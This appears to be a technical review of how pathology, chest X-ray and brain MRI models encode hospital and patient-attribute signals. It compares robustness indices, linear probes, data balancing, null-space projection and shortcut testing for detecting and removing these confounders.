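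Here i runs over all the tiles and j over the k nearest neighbours of each. y is the tissue or cancer type, c is the hospital, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The index is the number of neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type divided by the number from the same hospital. De Jong and colleagues used 50 neighbours and measured closeness by the angle between embeddings.

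For example, a tile might have these ten neighbours:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same tissue type | 4 | 2 |
| Other tissue type | 3 | 1 |

Six have the same tissue type and seven come from the same hospital, so the index for this tile alone would be 6/7, or 0.86. The real index adds up the counts over all tiles before dividing.

De Jong and colleagues calculated it for ten foundation models, using 2,000 TCGA tiles from five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. When a tile's nearest neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, the misleading neighbours often came from the tile's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbours did, compared with the 20 percent expected if the hospital made no difference.

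Logistic regression identified the hospital with 93 to 99 percent accuracy for ten of the eleven models. The exception, SRA_MoCo_v3, had trained on a small set of images from a single tissue and scored 69 percent. The probe and the index ranked Virchow and Virchow2 differently. Virchow2 had the higher index, but the hospital was slightly easier to predict from it (95.7 percent, against 93.2 for Virchow, using the shorter version of each embedding).

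These hospital accuracies may be somewhat inflated, because each slide supplied ten tiles and de Jong and colleagues do not say whether they kept tiles from the same slide together when they split the data for cross-validation. They also didn't hold cancer type fixed, but it can't have raised the accuracies much. Only 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer type and centre had data, but guessing the centre from cancer type alone would be right just 25 percent of the time, no better than always guessing one of the two largest centres.

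An index of 1 means the two signals are balanced, but both could be absent. In this set, two random tiles share a cancer type exactly as often as they share a centre (21 percent of the time), so an embedding with no information about either would also have an index of about 1.

### PathoROB uses a different scale

The two research groups then worked together on PathoROB, a public benchmark released in 2025 with three datasets, 28 tissue or disease classes and 34 medical centres. Its index has the same name but a different formula, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) set out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. It uses only the neighbours for which tissue and hospital conflict:

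index = tissue matches / (tissue matches + hospital matches)

A tissue match is a neighbour with the same tissue type from a different hospital, and a hospital match is a neighbour from the same hospital with a different tissue type. The ten neighbours in the example include two tissue matches and three hospital matches, so their index is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. PathoROB also excludes neighbours from the same slide because they would usually match on both tissue type and hospital.

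The new index runs from 0 to 1, and for any given set of neighbours it is above 0.5 exactly when the old one is above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Most of this range is above 0.5, on the tissue side. These scores can't be compared directly with Virchow2's earlier 1.2, which is on the old scale.

The average over the three datasets can hide large differences between them. Phikon-v2 averages 0.47, which looks nearly balanced. It scores 0.62 on TCGA and 0.77 on oesophageal cancer, but only 0.02 on lymph nodes from the Camelyon collections, where the hospital signal dominates in almost every conflict.

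### Both signals can be nearly perfect

Grisi and colleagues used nearest-neighbour classifiers to identify tumours and hospitals in the Camelyon data. The table shows the classifiers' balanced accuracy for some of the models, along with the PathoROB index and the share of tiles that contributed to it.

| Model | Tumour or normal | Hospital | Index | Tiles contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 31% |
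| H-optimus-0 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.66 | 24% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 13% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 17% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 68% |

Both accuracies can be high because most of a tile's closest neighbours share both its hospital and its tissue type. A tumour tile from Utrecht mostly has other tumour tiles from Utrecht around it, so a classifier will predict both correctly. The index depends on the few neighbours that share only one of the two, which is why Virchow2 and UNI have such different scores even though their hospital accuracies are only four points apart.

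This also means that the index can depend on a small part of the data. PathoROB finds the number of neighbours that best predicts tissue for each model, then uses the median across models, which is 11 for Camelyon. But the first neighbour that matches a tile in only one respect is typically about the 149th, so most tiles have no such neighbour among their 11 and don't count. UNI2-h's index uses 13 percent of the tiles and Virchow2's uses 31 percent, so the two indexes are based on partly different sets of images.

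The last row shows another reason to report tissue accuracy along with the index. DINOv2-B has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it is worse than all 20 at identifying tumours. Its hospital and tissue signals are both weaker than those of most of the models.

### A score for every tile

To include every tile, Grisi and colleagues proposed a margin that searches as far as necessary. Let a be the average distance from a tile to its five closest tissue matches, and b the average distance to its five closest hospital matches. Then

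margin = (b − a) / (b + a)

The margin is positive when the tissue matches are closer. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.20. The median margin on Camelyon was also 0.20 for both Virchow2 and another model, CONCH, so for a typical tile the hospital matches were 1.5 times as far away as the tissue matches.

A model can have a good median margin even if the hospital is the stronger signal for many tiles. The margin was zero or negative for 13 percent of tiles with Virchow2, 22 percent with CONCH, and 99 percent with Hibou-L, the lowest-ranked model. Even the best models had clearly negative average margins in their worst tenth of tiles. A researcher could check whether these tiles come mainly from one hospital or one kind of tumour, which a single index for the whole model doesn't show.

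The margin adds less for ranking models, because its ranking on Camelyon had a correlation of 0.95 with the index's. Nearest-neighbour hospital accuracy had a correlation of −0.95 with the index, so it gave nearly the same order in reverse, even though all 20 models scored between 91 and 100 percent.

### Slides within one hospital

Tiles also carry a signal for the slide they came from. Ebbert and Della Corte built PANDA-PLUS-Bench from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same Dutch hospital. Using seven models, they identified a tile's slide 81 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Accuracy stayed high after they removed all colour from the tiles. A slide signal this strong could have inflated de Jong and colleagues' accuracies for identifying hospitals.

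Each slide comes from a different patient, so the slide signal includes real biology as well as differences in preparation. This complicates another of the benchmark's measures. Ebbert and Della Corte used nearest neighbours to predict the Gleason pattern, which describes how abnormal prostate tissue looks. They first trained and tested within each slide, then trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth. Accuracy was 20 to 27 points lower on the new slide. The embeddings could be reflecting how staff prepared each slide, but tumours with the same pattern also vary between patients.

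HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signal, at 90 percent, but also the highest accuracy on new slides, at 59.7 percent. Part of its advantage may come from using larger tiles, 512 pixels wide instead of 224. The other six models scored 47 to 52 percent on new slides. Always guessing the most common pattern would be right for 46 percent of the tiles on an average slide, based on the benchmark's tile counts. If the reported figures are ordinary accuracies, several models barely beat that baseline, and the benchmark gives little basis for ranking them.

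### Fine-tuning raises the index

Two studies in 2026 raised the PathoROB index of existing models by training them further. In July, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues published results for ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced the SPECTRA method and applied it to seven models. The table gives the average index over the three PathoROB datasets. For models tested in both studies, it shows the July starting score, which differs from the November one by at most 0.011.

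| Model | Before | After the July method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | – |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.60 | – | 0.89 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | – |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| AquaViT | 0.79 | 0.88 | – |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 | 0.87 | – |
| Virchow | 0.82 | – | 0.89 |
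| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |

The November paper notes that the July paper still had no methods section as of September. SPECTRA's public training code uses a collection in which seven scanners imaged tissue stained in 13 ways, with matching positions marked on every image. For each tile, the model has to find the tile from the same position among 900 candidates, all from one other combination of scanner and stain. Recognising the scanner or stain doesn't help because all the candidates share them, so the model has to give the same tissue similar embeddings however the laboratory prepared it.

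Filiot and colleagues also grouped Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles without using labels. They compared the groups with the five hospitals and with tumour status, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the score for hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the score for tumour status from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

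The July models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Their gain in robustness therefore did not come simply from losing tissue information, a possibility raised by DINOv2-B's result.

SPECTRA also improved most of the other test results, but on one set of TCGA classification tasks, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. Its developers say the models may have lost either a shortcut or useful biological information, and they can't tell which from their experiments. They also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so SPECTRA's gains on the index are somewhat overstated.

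### How the index can rise while a linear probe still works

Neither the index nor the grouping shows whether fine-tuning removed the hospital signal or only made it smaller. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue, and the second is +2 for hospital A and −2 for hospital B. Two tumour tiles from different hospitals are 4 units apart, while a tumour tile and a normal tile from the same hospital are 2 apart. The same-hospital match is closer, so an index that counts only the closer kind of match is 0.

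Multiplying the second number by 0.1 puts the two tumour tiles 0.4 units apart, while the tumour and normal tiles from the same hospital stay 2 apart. The tissue matches are now closer, so the index rises to 1. But a linear probe still identifies the hospital every time, because the second number is still positive for hospital A and negative for hospital B. The probe's weight on that number just has to be ten times larger.

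Fine-tuning changes a network in more complicated ways than this, and it may actually remove some of the hospital information. A researcher could measure how much by fitting the same kind of linear probe to the embeddings before and after fine-tuning, with separate patients for training and testing. The penalty on large weights needs to be tuned separately for each set of embeddings. Otherwise, the probe might miss a signal only because it had become small.

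### Choosing a measure

A linear probe is the right test of whether a method has removed hospital information, because it can find a signal too small to have much effect on the distances between embeddings. But when the probes for all the models score near 100 percent, ranking the models requires a harder probing task.

The index is more relevant when people use the distances directly, for example to search for similar cases or group slides. It can also help predict a trained classifier's behaviour. In Grisi and colleagues' tests, models with a higher index or margin lost less accuracy when a linear tumour classifier was trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis were correlated.

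Both the index and the margin need tissue labels. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) proposed a measure that needs only hospital labels in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer*. They averaged the tile embeddings for each of 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals and used t-SNE to reduce each average to a point on a flat map. They then calculated the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to others from its own hospital with its average distance to points from the other hospital. If these are 2 and 5 units, the score is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. A score near 0 means the hospitals overlap on the map.

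Across their eight models, the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.69, and their correlation with de Jong and colleagues' index had an absolute value of 0.89. The measure is useful for quickly comparing models when the tissue is unlabelled. It is a poor test of whether hospital information is absent, because a two-dimensional map can lose a small signal that a linear probe would find in the full embedding. A low score can also come from a model that represents nothing well, as with DINOv2-B's index, so it needs to be read alongside a tissue or disease score once labels are available.

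## Whether a model uses the hospital signal it encodes

A linear probe has its own weights, so it can recover the hospital from an embedding even if the network's disease prediction doesn't depend on that information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses an attribute.

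To test whether a model uses the hospital signal, researchers have to intervene and measure the effect on the disease prediction. They can change how strongly disease and hospital are correlated in the training data, remove the hospital signal from the embedding, or train a series of networks that encode the signal with different strengths.

### Adding a second hospital to the training data

Compton and colleagues trained a network on one hospital, tested it on that hospital and a second one, then added the second hospital to the training data and tested again. They did this for 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels, which gave 108 settings, each with three training runs.

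They divided the test images into four groups, the images with and without the disease at each hospital, and calculated the accuracy within each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. Unlike overall accuracy, it can't stay high if the network misses most of the sick patients at one hospital.

When Compton and colleagues added images from a second hospital to the training set, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 settings. The count alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because random differences between training runs would lower accuracy in about half the settings even if the extra images had no effect. But the extra images should have helped, since they came from the same hospital as two of the four test groups. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original, the share of settings that got worse rose from 43 to 51 percent.

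To check whether the networks were using the hospital, the researchers compared two groups of images. For example, if the training data combines CheXpert, where effusions are common, with PadChest, where they are rare, a network relying only on the hospital would predict an effusion for every CheXpert image and for no PadChest image. CheXpert images with an effusion and PadChest images without one form the shortcut group, because this rule classifies them correctly. The leftover group contains the images it gets wrong, which are CheXpert images without an effusion and PadChest images with one.

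A network that starts using the hospital signal should become more accurate on the shortcut group and less accurate on the leftover group. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell. If the two accuracies had moved at random, this pattern would be expected in a quarter to a half of those settings. In 44 of the 47, the worst of the four groups was part of the leftover group.

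The pattern helps to rule out the simpler explanation that adding a hospital with little disease made the network less likely to predict disease anywhere. That would lower accuracy for sick patients at both hospitals and raise it for healthy ones, so half of each group would gain and half would lose.

The networks' tendency not to predict disease probably lowers worst-group accuracy itself. The median was only 16 percent for pneumonia and 36 percent for cardiomegaly, most likely because the networks were trained on data with few sick patients and rarely predicted disease. For most diseases, worst-group accuracy also fell further when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the first, which fits both explanations.

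### Equalising disease rates

If the correlation between hospital and disease causes the problem, removing it from the training data should help. Compton and colleagues removed it by discarding disease-free images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but the balanced pair beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where adding the second hospital's data had helped.

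Balancing can discard much of a dataset. PadChest has about 310 images with a pneumothorax label among its 100,000. Matching CheXpert's rate of 9.25 percent would mean keeping those 310 and only about 3,000 others, which discards nearly 97 percent of the collection. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, balancing did harm in 16 percent of settings, compared with 27 percent when the size was not fixed.

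Discarding healthy patients also raises the share of sick ones. In this example, pneumothorax rises from 6.2 to 9.25 percent of the combined data. Some of the benefit in the 45 settings may therefore have come from networks that predicted disease more readily, regardless of hospital. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem in their pneumonia experiment by keeping the overall disease rate at 5 percent and changing only how the cases were divided between hospitals.

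Balancing can also fail in a way that more data wouldn't fix. Suppose an image reveals only one number, the brightness of the lungs. Disease adds 1 to it, and so does hospital A's scanner. A brightness of 2 means a sick patient at A, and 0 means a healthy patient at B. A brightness of 1 could mean a sick patient at B or a healthy patient at A. Even if both hospitals have the same disease rate, a network can only guess which of these last two groups a patient belongs to, and together they make up the leftover group.

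If the image also revealed the hospital perfectly, the network could subtract the scanner's contribution and diagnose everyone correctly. A clear hospital signal can therefore make balancing work better. Puli and colleagues made this theoretical argument, and Compton and colleagues apply it to atelectasis.

### Tying tumours to one hospital

Kömen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen pathology embeddings to separate tumour from normal tissue, using 30,000 tiles from the two Dutch hospitals in CAMELYON16, Radboud and Utrecht. Each training set had equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles. They varied the correlation between hospital and tissue type in steps by changing only how the tumour and normal tiles were divided between the hospitals.

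| Training set | Radboud, tumour and normal | Utrecht, tumour and normal | Training accuracy from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 and 7,500 | 7,500 and 7,500 | 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 and 10,000 | 67% |
| 3 | 12,500 and 2,500 | 2,500 and 12,500 | 83% |
| 4 | 15,000 and 0 | 0 and 15,000 | 100% |

The test set reversed the correlation, with 5,000 normal tiles from Radboud and 5,000 tumour tiles from Utrecht. A classifier that had learned to recognise Radboud instead of tumours would misclassify every tile. Accuracy was above 90 percent after training on the first set, clearly lower by the third, and below 50 percent after the fourth, with some models near 20 percent.

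Below-chance accuracy is strong evidence that the classifiers followed the hospital. In the fourth training set, however, the tumour and hospital labels are identical. Nothing in the data indicates which one the classifier should learn, so the result shows only that the hospital was easier to pick up. The third set is more informative because a classifier could do better there by recognising tumours than by recognising hospitals.

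Stain normalisation raised accuracy on the unequal sets, but accuracy was still below chance after the fourth set. This fits the earlier finding that normalisation leaves site information that a linear classifier can use.

Recent models such as Virchow and UNI held up slightly better on the second and third sets than older ones such as Ciga, even though the hospital was generally easier to predict from their embeddings. Kömen and colleagues leave the cause open, but it may be that there is a limit to how much the hospital should change a prediction. In the third training set, a Radboud tile is five times as likely to be tumour as normal, so the best classifier should multiply the odds of tumour by five for Radboud and divide them by five for Utrecht. Once the hospital is perfectly readable, a stronger hospital signal can't justify a larger adjustment.

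A stronger tumour signal can outweigh the hospital adjustment. Suppose the tumour evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. If that evidence alone gives 90 percent accuracy, adding the adjustment lowers accuracy on the reversed test set to 74 percent. If the evidence alone gives 98 percent, accuracy falls only to 95 percent. A hospital probe would score 100 percent in both cases.

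These experiments concern the classifiers that Kömen and colleagues trained, because the foundation models don't make diagnoses. Whether a classifier depends on the hospital can vary with its training data, even when the embedding is the same.

### Better predictions with the confounder still readable

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured dependence and encoding in the same networks, but for confounders (attributes correlated with the disease) other than the hospital. In their chest X-ray experiment, the networks detected effusions in CheXpert images, and the confounder was the patient's sex. They chose training images so that 95 percent paired one sex with effusion and the other with no effusion. They then tested the networks on one set where sex and effusion were uncorrelated and another where the correlation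 was reversed.

They compared ordinary training with several remedies. Oversampling repeats images of the rare combinations of sex and effusion until the two are no longer correlated. Adversarial training penalises the network when a second classifier can identify the patient's sex. A third method splits the embedding into one part for effusion and one for sex, and penalises the distance correlation between them, a measure of statistical dependence. The last column shows how often a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify sex from the part of the embedding used for effusion.

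| Training method | AUC, no correlation | AUC, reversed correlation | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Sex was about equally readable after oversampling (67 percent) and adversarial training (69 percent), but the AUC on the reversed test set was 0.84 with oversampling and 0.64 with adversarial training. So the amount of information about sex doesn't explain how much the predictions depended on sex. The last method removed nearly all the remaining information about sex, but this added only 0.01 to the AUC of oversampling.

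The contrast was sharper in two other experiments. On retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the confounder, oversampling raised the reversed AUC from 0.74 to 0.90, while the share of cases in which the pattern could be read fell only from 84 to 80 percent. On handwritten digits with line thickness as the confounder, oversampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.97, even though thickness became slightly easier to read.

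### Training a network to hide the hospital

Another way to test dependence is to remove the hospital signal and measure how disease prediction changes. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, tried to remove it during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled X-rays from NIH and CheXpert to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same image. They also trained a second version of the network with an added classifier that predicted the hospital from the embedding.

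The second version used gradient reversal. This method updates the attached classifier's weights to reduce its error in identifying the hospital, but updates the network's weights in the opposite direction, to increase that error.

Afterwards, Bouaziz and Chebouba froze both networks and fitted new linear probes to tell NIH from CheXpert. The probes were 98.9 percent accurate on the network without the hospital classifier and 85.0 percent on the network with it. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the method weakened the hospital signal but didn't remove it.

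They then trained a linear pneumonia classifier on each frozen network, using only NIH labels. On images from a pneumonia challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the average AUC over three runs fell from 0.780 to 0.724. The drop is about as large as its standard error, because results with the hospital classifier varied widely between runs. On CheXpert, the AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but only eight of the 202 test images showed pneumonia.

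The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit because all the pneumonia labels came from NIH. The hospital therefore could not predict pneumonia in the classifier's training data, so there was no hospital shortcut to remove. The RSNA data is also a weak test of how the classifier performs at a new hospital, because the challenge organisers took the images from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them. Training the pneumonia classifier on two hospitals with different disease rates and testing it on the leftover group would better test whether weakening the hospital signal makes the classifier depend on it less.

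### Why removing one direction isn't enough

Researchers can remove the hospital signal directly from a frozen network's embeddings. The simplest method is to fit a hospital probe and remove each embedding's component along the probe's weight vector w. If disease accuracy then falls, one might conclude that the network needed the hospital signal, and otherwise that it did not use it.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the hospital information usually survives when the probe's direction is removed. Suppose an embedding contains the hospital twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the hospital perfectly. The network's predictions will change if its next step reads the first number but not if it reads the second, even though the embedding still encodes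 the hospital in both cases.

Jiang tested this on small networks that process sequences, using tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In one network, a probe read the answer with 98.7 percent accuracy. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe scored 98.8 percent. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, network and training run, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

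Iterative null-space projection removes such copies one after another. Applied to the hospital, it works like this:

1. Fit a linear hospital probe and scale its weights to length 1, giving a direction u.
2. Remove that direction from every embedding by computing h′ = h − (h·u)u.
3. Fit a new probe on the changed embeddings. If it still beats chance on unseen images, remove its direction too, and repeat.
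4. When no new probe beats chance, remove all the collected directions while the network runs, and measure its disease accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original embeddings and compare the results.

With more than two hospitals, each round removes several directions, because the probe has a set of weights for each hospital.

The last step matters because removing many directions damages a network regardless of what they encode. On a task that involved counting nested brackets, Jiang had to remove 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random dimensions reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by 31 to 64 percent.

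The full procedure led to the opposite conclusion from removing a single direction. On the odd-or-even task and a task that involved combining permutations, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by less than 5 percent. Removing all the collected directions reduced it by between 78 and 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 4 percent for random directions.

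In the remaining combination, the network did not need the information. After 23 rounds, a new probe scored 51.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task. We would hope to see this result for a hospital signal that a disease network encodes but doesn't use.

### Removing the site from brain scans

Rahbar applied this method to the frozen brain MRI networks. At the last stage, it lowered the chance-corrected site score from 0.94 to 0.07. ComBat, which shifts and rescales each feature so that its mean and spread match across sites, lowered the score to zero.

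Rahbar then trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the remaining site. For predicting sex, balanced accuracy was 58.0 percent with the site signal in place, 62.6 percent after null-space projection and 61.6 percent after ComBat. Neither gain was statistically significant, nor were the changes for autism diagnosis. Removing the site signal did not detectably reduce accuracy, but accuracy was low to begin with, so it could not have fallen far.

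Segmentation, which outlines each brain structure, gave a very different result. Rahbar trained a decoder to draw the outlines from the network's feature maps and scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Removing the site directions at only the last stage did not change the score. Removing them at all five stages lowered the score at new sites from 0.84 to 0.18, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83.

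The score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for the brain's white matter, but from 0.89 to 0.03 for the putamen, a small structure deep in the brain.

Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode the site also encode anatomy. This is plausible, but the decoder was trained on the original feature maps and not retrained after the removal, so it may have failed partly because its input was unfamiliar. The random directions are also an imperfect comparison, since they may account for much less of the variation in the feature maps than the site directions do. Jiang's single-direction experiments included random directions chosen to have similar variance. Using such directions here and retraining the decoder would show how much anatomical information the removal destroyed.

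Even if the anatomy was lost, the result wouldn't show that the decoder used the site to draw outlines. The decoder had already scored 0.84 at sites it had never seen, where knowledge of the training sites could hardly have helped. Performance can fall after site information is removed because the task depends on it, or because the removal also took out other information the task needs.

### Removing an attribute and retraining the classifier

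In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained the classifier after each removal. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, six frozen networks, ten findings and 24 patient attributes, including sex, race and other illnesses.

They removed each attribute from the embeddings by confound regression, then trained a new classifier for each finding on what remained. They called the resulting drop in AUC the attribute's dependence. The correction applies to every number in the embedding, so in Jiang's example it would remove both copies.

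| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The easiest of the three attributes to predict mattered least. The odds ratio, which is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it, tracked dependence better than predictability did. The absolute value of its logarithm explained about half of the variation in dependence across all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and network.

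A model can depend on an attribute in this sense without using it as a shortcut. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up in the lungs, so removing information about it may remove real signs of those findings. The removal is also only linear, and a small neural network could still identify sex afterward with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method, the order of the attributes stayed the same.

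All the images came from one hospital, so the study couldn't measure dependence on the hospital. The same procedure would work on images pooled from two hospitals. Edema in CheXpert and PadChest would be a good test, because at the rates Compton and colleagues report, the odds of edema are about 28 times higher in CheXpert than in PadChest. The test set should have equal disease rates at both hospitals, because otherwise removing a harmful shortcut would lower the AUC, just as removing a real sign of disease would.

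### Varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute

In *shortcut testing*, researchers train many versions of a network that encode an attribute to different degrees and check whether their errors change with how strongly they encode it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with age as the attribute. The researchers trained networks on NIH images to detect effusion and gave each a second output that predicted the patient's age. They scaled the training signal from the age output by 25 different values and trained five networks at each, for a total of 125. Positive values encouraged the network to encode age, and negative values discouraged it through gradient reversal.

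They froze each network and fitted a linear probe for age. They also measured unfairness as how steeply the network's true and false positive rates changed with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode age less clearly should be fairer, so the age probe's error should correlate negatively with unfairness.

They ran the test on the original training data and on two subsets, one chosen to widen the age gap between patients with and without an effusion and the other to remove it.

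| Training data | Age gap | Correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Gap removed | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The test detected a shortcut where Brown and colleagues had created one and none where they had removed the correlation. They also compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but were trained on the two different subsets. Unfairness was 24 times higher in the networks trained on the subset with the wider gap, a difference that an age probe alone would have missed.

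The result is less clear near the significance threshold. Brown and colleagues found that a network for skin conditions performed unequally by age for acne, but they concluded that age encoding wasn't the main cause because the correlation of −0.18 had a p-value of 0.07. That correlation is not much weaker than the −0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The training signal for age can also change other features, so it helps to check that overall accuracy stays similar. Brown and colleagues excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8 for this part of the analysis.

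*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) treats encoding as more important. It reports that frozen disease networks for X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode attributes such as age, race and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to performance gaps between groups. This is partly compatible with the position of Brown and colleagues, who also found larger gaps where encoding was stronger when the training data contained a correlation to exploit. But comparing networks trained on different data can't establish the cause, because a strong correlation between attribute and disease could increase both the encoding and the gap.

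Glocker and colleagues tried a simpler version, adding outputs for sex and race to a disease network without varying their strength. For the "No Finding" label in CheXpert, the false positive rate had been 20 percent for both women and men. With the added outputs, it was 23 percent for women and 18 percent for men. In MIMIC-CXR, the rates went from 21 and 19 percent to 20 percent for both. So encouraging the network to encode sex had no consistent effect on the gap between women and men.

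They also found that a gap in error rates between groups can come from the makeup of the test set. In CheXpert, the false positive rate for "No Finding" was 23 percent for Black patients and 20 percent for White patients. After they resampled the test images so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, the rate was 20 percent for both. A test of hospital dependence needs the same precaution, since a network may make more errors at one hospital only because the patients there are older or sicker.

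To adapt shortcut testing to hospitals, one could replace the age output with a hospital output and measure accuracy on the leftover group. If accuracy on that group rose steadily as the networks encoded the hospital less clearly, while accuracy within each hospital stayed about the same, that would be good evidence of a hospital shortcut.

### Confidence curves in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP without changing the correlation, the signal or its strength. They fitted disease probes at 17 depths of the frozen network and compared the probes' confidence, meaning how far the predicted probability is from 0.5, between groups of patients. They interpreted how confidence changed with depth using earlier work by Boland and colleagues, who had added artificial shortcuts to images. In that work, noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers,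 while a small coloured square affected it in later ones.

For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks and then rose. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it rose more for those with a chest drain than for those without. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a shortcut based on drains, which are small like the coloured squares. The AUC was also slightly higher for patients with drains (0.840) than without (0.812).

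Other explanations fit the same curves. A pneumothorax is also a local feature, so if a probe detected the disease itself, its confidence could rise at the same depth. Confidence doesn't show which class the probe predicts, and some drain labels were wrong. For scanner differences in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block. However, one of the scanners had only four test images with a pneumothorax, and its images also carried an "R" marker.

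The study's evidence about probes trained on MedCLIP's embeddings is therefore observational, but it can suggest which shortcuts to test. Retraining the pneumothorax probe on data in which drains are equally common with and without the disease would test its reliance on drains directly. If the retrained probe is more accurate for patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, the original probe probably relied on drains.
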